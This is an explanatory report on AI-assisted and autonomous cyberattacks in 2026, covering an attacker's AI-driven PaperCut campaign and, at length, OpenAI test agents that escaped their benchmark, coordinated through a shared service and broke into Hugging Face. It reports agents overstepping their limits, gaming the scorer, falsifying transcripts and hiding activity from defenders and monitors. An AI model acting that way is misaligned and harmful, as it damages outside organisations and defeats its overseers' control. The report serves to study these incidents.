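In the PaperCut attacks of late August and early September 2026, investigators could see much more of how an attacker worked with AI. PaperCut, which makes print management software, warned of a serious vulnerability on 27 August, when other attackers were already exploiting it. Four days later, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began building a campaign around two PaperCut flaws.

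GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, reconstructed the timeline. The attacker started with an empty workspace, took control of a first real server in just under four hours, and gained full control of that victim's Windows network about two hours later. The attacker began the main campaign the next morning and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In total, GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

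Far fewer of these break-ins went deep:

| Stage reached | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Credentials collected | 280 | 64% |
| Deeper system or network secrets obtained | 147 | 33% |
| Full control of the Windows network | 12 | 3% |

The last row is not a success rate, because the attacker did not follow up on every victim. Where the attacker gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. The campaign had gained access to many victims but had not yet got far inside most of them, and GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, lock files or sell the access. Most of the 440 cases were therefore not observed end-to-end intrusions.

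A second security company found campaign files that the attacker had left on a public server. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* concludes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". The files record what the AI assistant had finished, what was blocking it and what it should try next, so that a later session could continue the work. They also show that a person was involved, since one note records that the user interrupted a long scan and another that the user had requested the task. GreyNoise likewise found that, about 80 minutes into the project, the AI system had asked the attacker for permission to continue.

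Ordinary software handled much of the remaining work. It could process up to 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. AI seems to have helped most between runs, by working out why attempts had failed and changing the code. For example, one file sorted 291 failed targets by cause so the next attempt could deal with each problem separately. Agents in the Canadian tests often lacked this ability to recover from failure, but here a person was available to step in.

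GreyNoise describes the campaign as the work of "hundreds of AI agents" using a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Blackpoint Cyber attributes the parallel processing to the conventional program. Both can be right if the agents were operating that program, but the difference matters for interpreting the campaign's speed, because breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds required no decision by a model if the program already had the targets and a working exploit.

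The mass break-ins and much of the credential collection therefore ran without a person acting on each target. GreyNoise's timeline also includes a bug that the system found and fixed automatically. A person directed the project and was at least sometimes present while the AI system developed the exploit. It is unclear how much a person did in the 12 networks that the attacker fully controlled.

### Two other cases

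In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who sent orders to an AI agent through the messaging service Telegram. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, searched for targets and their vulnerabilities, downloaded public exploits and launched attacks without human help, but its initial attempts at exploitation failed. Unlike exploit_agent, it relied on exploits that other people had written.

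Google described a more successful operation in September, according to ITPro. An attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The agent managed the scanning and fixed problems without manual intervention. The prepared instructions served as a playbook, so a person had done some of the planning in advance, much as in the GTG-2002 extortion case. The campaign also went no further than collecting credentials, which an attacker would normally need to use or sell to make money.

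### Why attack records rarely show who made a decision

Suppose someone copies the contracts from the architects' file server at three in the morning. The server's log may show the account, the time and the files, but the entries would look the same whether a person gave the command, a script ran on a schedule, or an AI agent read the folder names and picked the most promising one. Very fast copying would rule out a person, but it wouldn't distinguish a script from an AI agent.

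Early coverage of the PaperCut attacks shows how hard it is for victims to tell whether a person or an AI agent is attacking them. SecurityWeek's *PaperCut Exploitation Escalates to Active Intrusions* said attackers had moved on to "hands-on-keyboard activity", which usually means a person working inside a victim's network. The phrase may have referred to other attackers using the same flaws, but an agent that reads each result before choosing its next command would leave similar traces.

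It can be hard to tell even whether AI wrote an exploit. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit "that we believe was developed with AI". Attack counts are even weaker evidence of AI's role. Google recorded 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI may have caused part of that rise, but the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws.

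AI providers can see more, because they have the attacker's requests and the model's responses. These records show what the model proposed and did, but not what the attacker did in another window or with another company's model. The attacker in Unit 42's case had set up models from at least five families. Anthropic's 80–90% estimate for GTG-1002 has the same limits.

MITRE's catalogue classifies what attackers do, not who or what decided to do it, so it doesn't solve this problem. Guru and colleagues note that it has no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack by itself. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, but it received the maximum risk score of 100 because of how its operators organised the work around AI agents.

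The attacker's own files are usually the best evidence. Investigators had such files for exploit_agent, the PaperCut campaign and Unit 42's case only because of mistakes. In Unit 42's case, the agent made the mistake by starting a file server that exposed its working directory. Public knowledge of autonomy in real attacks therefore comes disproportionately from careless operators, and more skilled groups may use AI differently.

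The PaperCut attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but 20 of the 440 compromised systems were in countries on it. GreyNoise presents this as a case of agents straying from their instructions, but isn't sure why it happened. Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker's exclusions changed during the campaign, and that the agents were later told to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 systems. The attacker had also tested exploits on servers in Africa before applying the list. Some of the apparent disobedience may therefore be the result of the attacker changing the instructions.

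Settling such questions would require records of every instruction, every approval and every proposal that a person rejected. An AI developer is more likely to have these records when the agents are its own, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

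## Intrusions by AI agents that no attacker directed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had asked them to. In GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the important steps, so it was hard to tell how far the model would have got without them. At Hugging Face, the agents had to pick targets, correct mistakes and spot invented passwords themselves, because no human attacker was there to do it.

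The records are also unusually good. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face recovered logs of about 17,600 actions. OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on about 1,300 transcripts they examined during six days at the company. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and that they may not have caught them all.

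### What the agents had been set to do

OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to run ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model has to exploit a known flaw in a given program. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on Sol, a model of similar scale.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that its version has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Agents that got stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all used. They began using it as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

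The agents expected Hugging Face to have material about the test. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

### The intrusion in order

The agents left their test environment and reached the public internet on 8 July. The table lists their actions from then on, based on OpenAI's record, with times in UTC.

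| Time | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Reconnaissance | Agents looked for material about their tasks at Hugging Face |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Setting up a base | Agents ran their own code in an outside application, which they then used as a base |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Finding credentials | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Initial access | A Hugging Face server disclosed internal credentials |
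| 11 July, 16:07 | Initial access | An agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 11–12 July | Privilege escalation and lateral movement | Agents gained administrator-level access and spread to other groups of servers |
| 12 July | Collection | Agents downloaded a private 731 MB file of benchmark data |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Removal | Agents copied out private source code |

The agents went from their first command on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. In total, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for databases, the company's internal messaging and its private network. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached the live service.

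The damage to customers was small. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they measure different things. Hugging Face's recovered log covers about four and a half days, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, but this includes the agents' preparations elsewhere. SANS, a security training organisation, puts the intrusion at about four days. Hugging Face describes "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure" in a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This matches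 OpenAI's record, in which 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of credentials and the last logged action. Two and a half days is therefore the better figure for the intrusion itself.

According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of the agents' actions took place on 11 July, the day they first got in. At about 01:30 the next morning, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them but don't know which. The remaining agents stole source code almost a day later, which shows that they could continue without those coordinators.

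### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the system connected the signs of the attack. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, it then failed to alert the staff on call. The intrusion ran through the weekend, and the company locked out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July. It also replaced the stolen credentials, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. The company discovered the intrusion quickly by Mandiant's figures, but the agents had already taken the source code.

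Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that the company had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop", but no human had initiated the attack. The company had correctly recognised from its logs that the attack was autonomous, but it could not determine from them whether a person had ordered it.

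OpenAI took longer despite earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared software service. It rebuilt the service and resumed the tests two days later.

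On 19 July, more than eleven days after the agents reached the internet, an alert about an attack on OpenAI's own systems finally led to the discovery. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI blocked the test and, on 25 July, stopped all use and training of the research model.

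On 19 July, agents also moved faster than defenders who had received an alert at 12:03. By 14:43, the agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the store where OpenAI kept them, and by 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. The agents did have the advantage of starting inside OpenAI's network, and some reused material left behind by earlier runs.

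### What 700 agents could do that one could not

The successful steps came from different agents. One found the credentials and later extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. A second reproduced that result and posted it on the board. A third was the first to run commands on a server, and then helped coordinate the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

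Sharing results makes a large group of agents much more effective. Suppose an intrusion has two hard steps, one after the other, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of getting past each step. A lone agent would succeed about once in 40,000 attempts. If 700 agents worked separately, the chance that at least one would complete both steps would be only about 2%. But if the first agent past a step told the others how to do it, the group would have a 97% chance of getting past each step and a 94% chance of completing both.

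Real agents would gain less than this, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. But Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent could not have done alone, though they ran no experiments to confirm it. One Sol agent's experience also fits the example. The agent reproduced the published method, got into one server and read some information about that machine, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to go further.

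Few attackers could run tens of thousands of agents, but they might not need so many. OpenAI has not published the agents' budgets. If each of the 700 agents had used 100 million tokens, the total would be about $60,000 at AISI's price of $85 per 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6. A successful ransomware group could afford that, but it would also need a model as capable as OpenAI's with the safeguards off.

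OpenAI writes that the agents, as a group, "successfully completed its objectives". They did complete the technical stages, but Wijk and colleagues found that they never discovered a general way to fool the scorer. They did not need one, because within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the answers to their tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. The agents broke into a company because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so their technical skill was well ahead of their judgement about what was worth doing.

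### Other targets and other developers' tests

Hugging Face was not the only place the agents got into. The targets had very different defences:

| Target | Stages completed | Defences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | All, from reconnaissance to removing data | Live company network with automated monitoring, but the alert did not reach staff | Agents took private code, credentials and benchmark data |
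| An application hosted by the cloud company Modal | Initial access and full control of one container | No login required | Agents used it as a base, but did not compromise Modal's platform |
| OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | Privilege escalation and lateral movement, starting from inside | Monitored, with responders acting after five and a half hours | Agents read 956 secrets before OpenAI stopped the runs |

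The application on Modal's cloud was an easy target, so breaking into it proves little about what the agents could do to a company. But taking it over let them prepare their own infrastructure, a step most tests leave out.

Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI have also disclosed incidents during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Running code on someone else's machine is initial access, so on its own this case is weaker evidence about the later stages of an intrusion than the Hugging Face case.

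AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% of runs (95% interval about 4% to 14%). This rate helps in estimating how often agents overstep their instructions in such tests, but an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than an intrusion. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

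### What the accidents can show about capability

The Hugging Face case shows that, by July 2026, AI agents could carry out every technical stage of an intrusion against a real company. It meets the first two conditions for "unaided", since no person acted during the attack and nobody supplied access to Hugging Face. It is less certain that the case meets the third, a general-purpose scaffold, although OpenAI had not given the agents a plan for attacking a company. Unlike AISI's simulated corporate network, the target contained no attack route planted by a test designer. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had reported no known case of such an attack.

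The difficulty of the target is less clear. OpenAI says the agents attacked "hardened production environments". But according to TechTrenches, Hugging Face judged that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could have found them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the speed and autonomy were new but the techniques were not. Once inside, the agents relied heavily on stolen credentials. The network was defended, since Hugging Face noticed and ended the attack, but the case is weak evidence about what agents can do against networks with strong controls throughout. It is therefore consistent with Sol's later failure on AISI's hardened Zero Energy range.

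One success also doesn't show how likely agents are to break into a typical company. Nobody can estimate that without a count of the organisations that agents tried and failed to enter. OpenAI mentions a variety of unsuccessful attempts, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents had used the message board to attack other targets. OpenAI found this intrusion partly because its agents later attacked its own systems, so quieter intrusions may have gone unnoticed.

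The agents also had no instruction to stay hidden from defenders, though they made some effort to conceal their activity. Hugging Face had to decrypt many of their programs and separate real activity from decoys, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small sections that agents had falsified. But where agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they said it was to fool the scorer, and the falsified sections that Wijk and colleagues found were obvious tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously. None of this shows that agents could stay in a network for months, as a spy would want, or turn stolen files into money.

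Safeguards affect how far these cases apply to ordinary users. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software in its public products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. The instructions and software reduce how often agents attempt attacks without reducing their ability to carry them out.

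OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to the impossible tasks, to training that had sometimes rewarded cheating, and to messages from other agents. Fixing those causes could prevent similar accidents, but it would do little to stop a criminal who had an equally capable model without safeguards and could tell it to attack.
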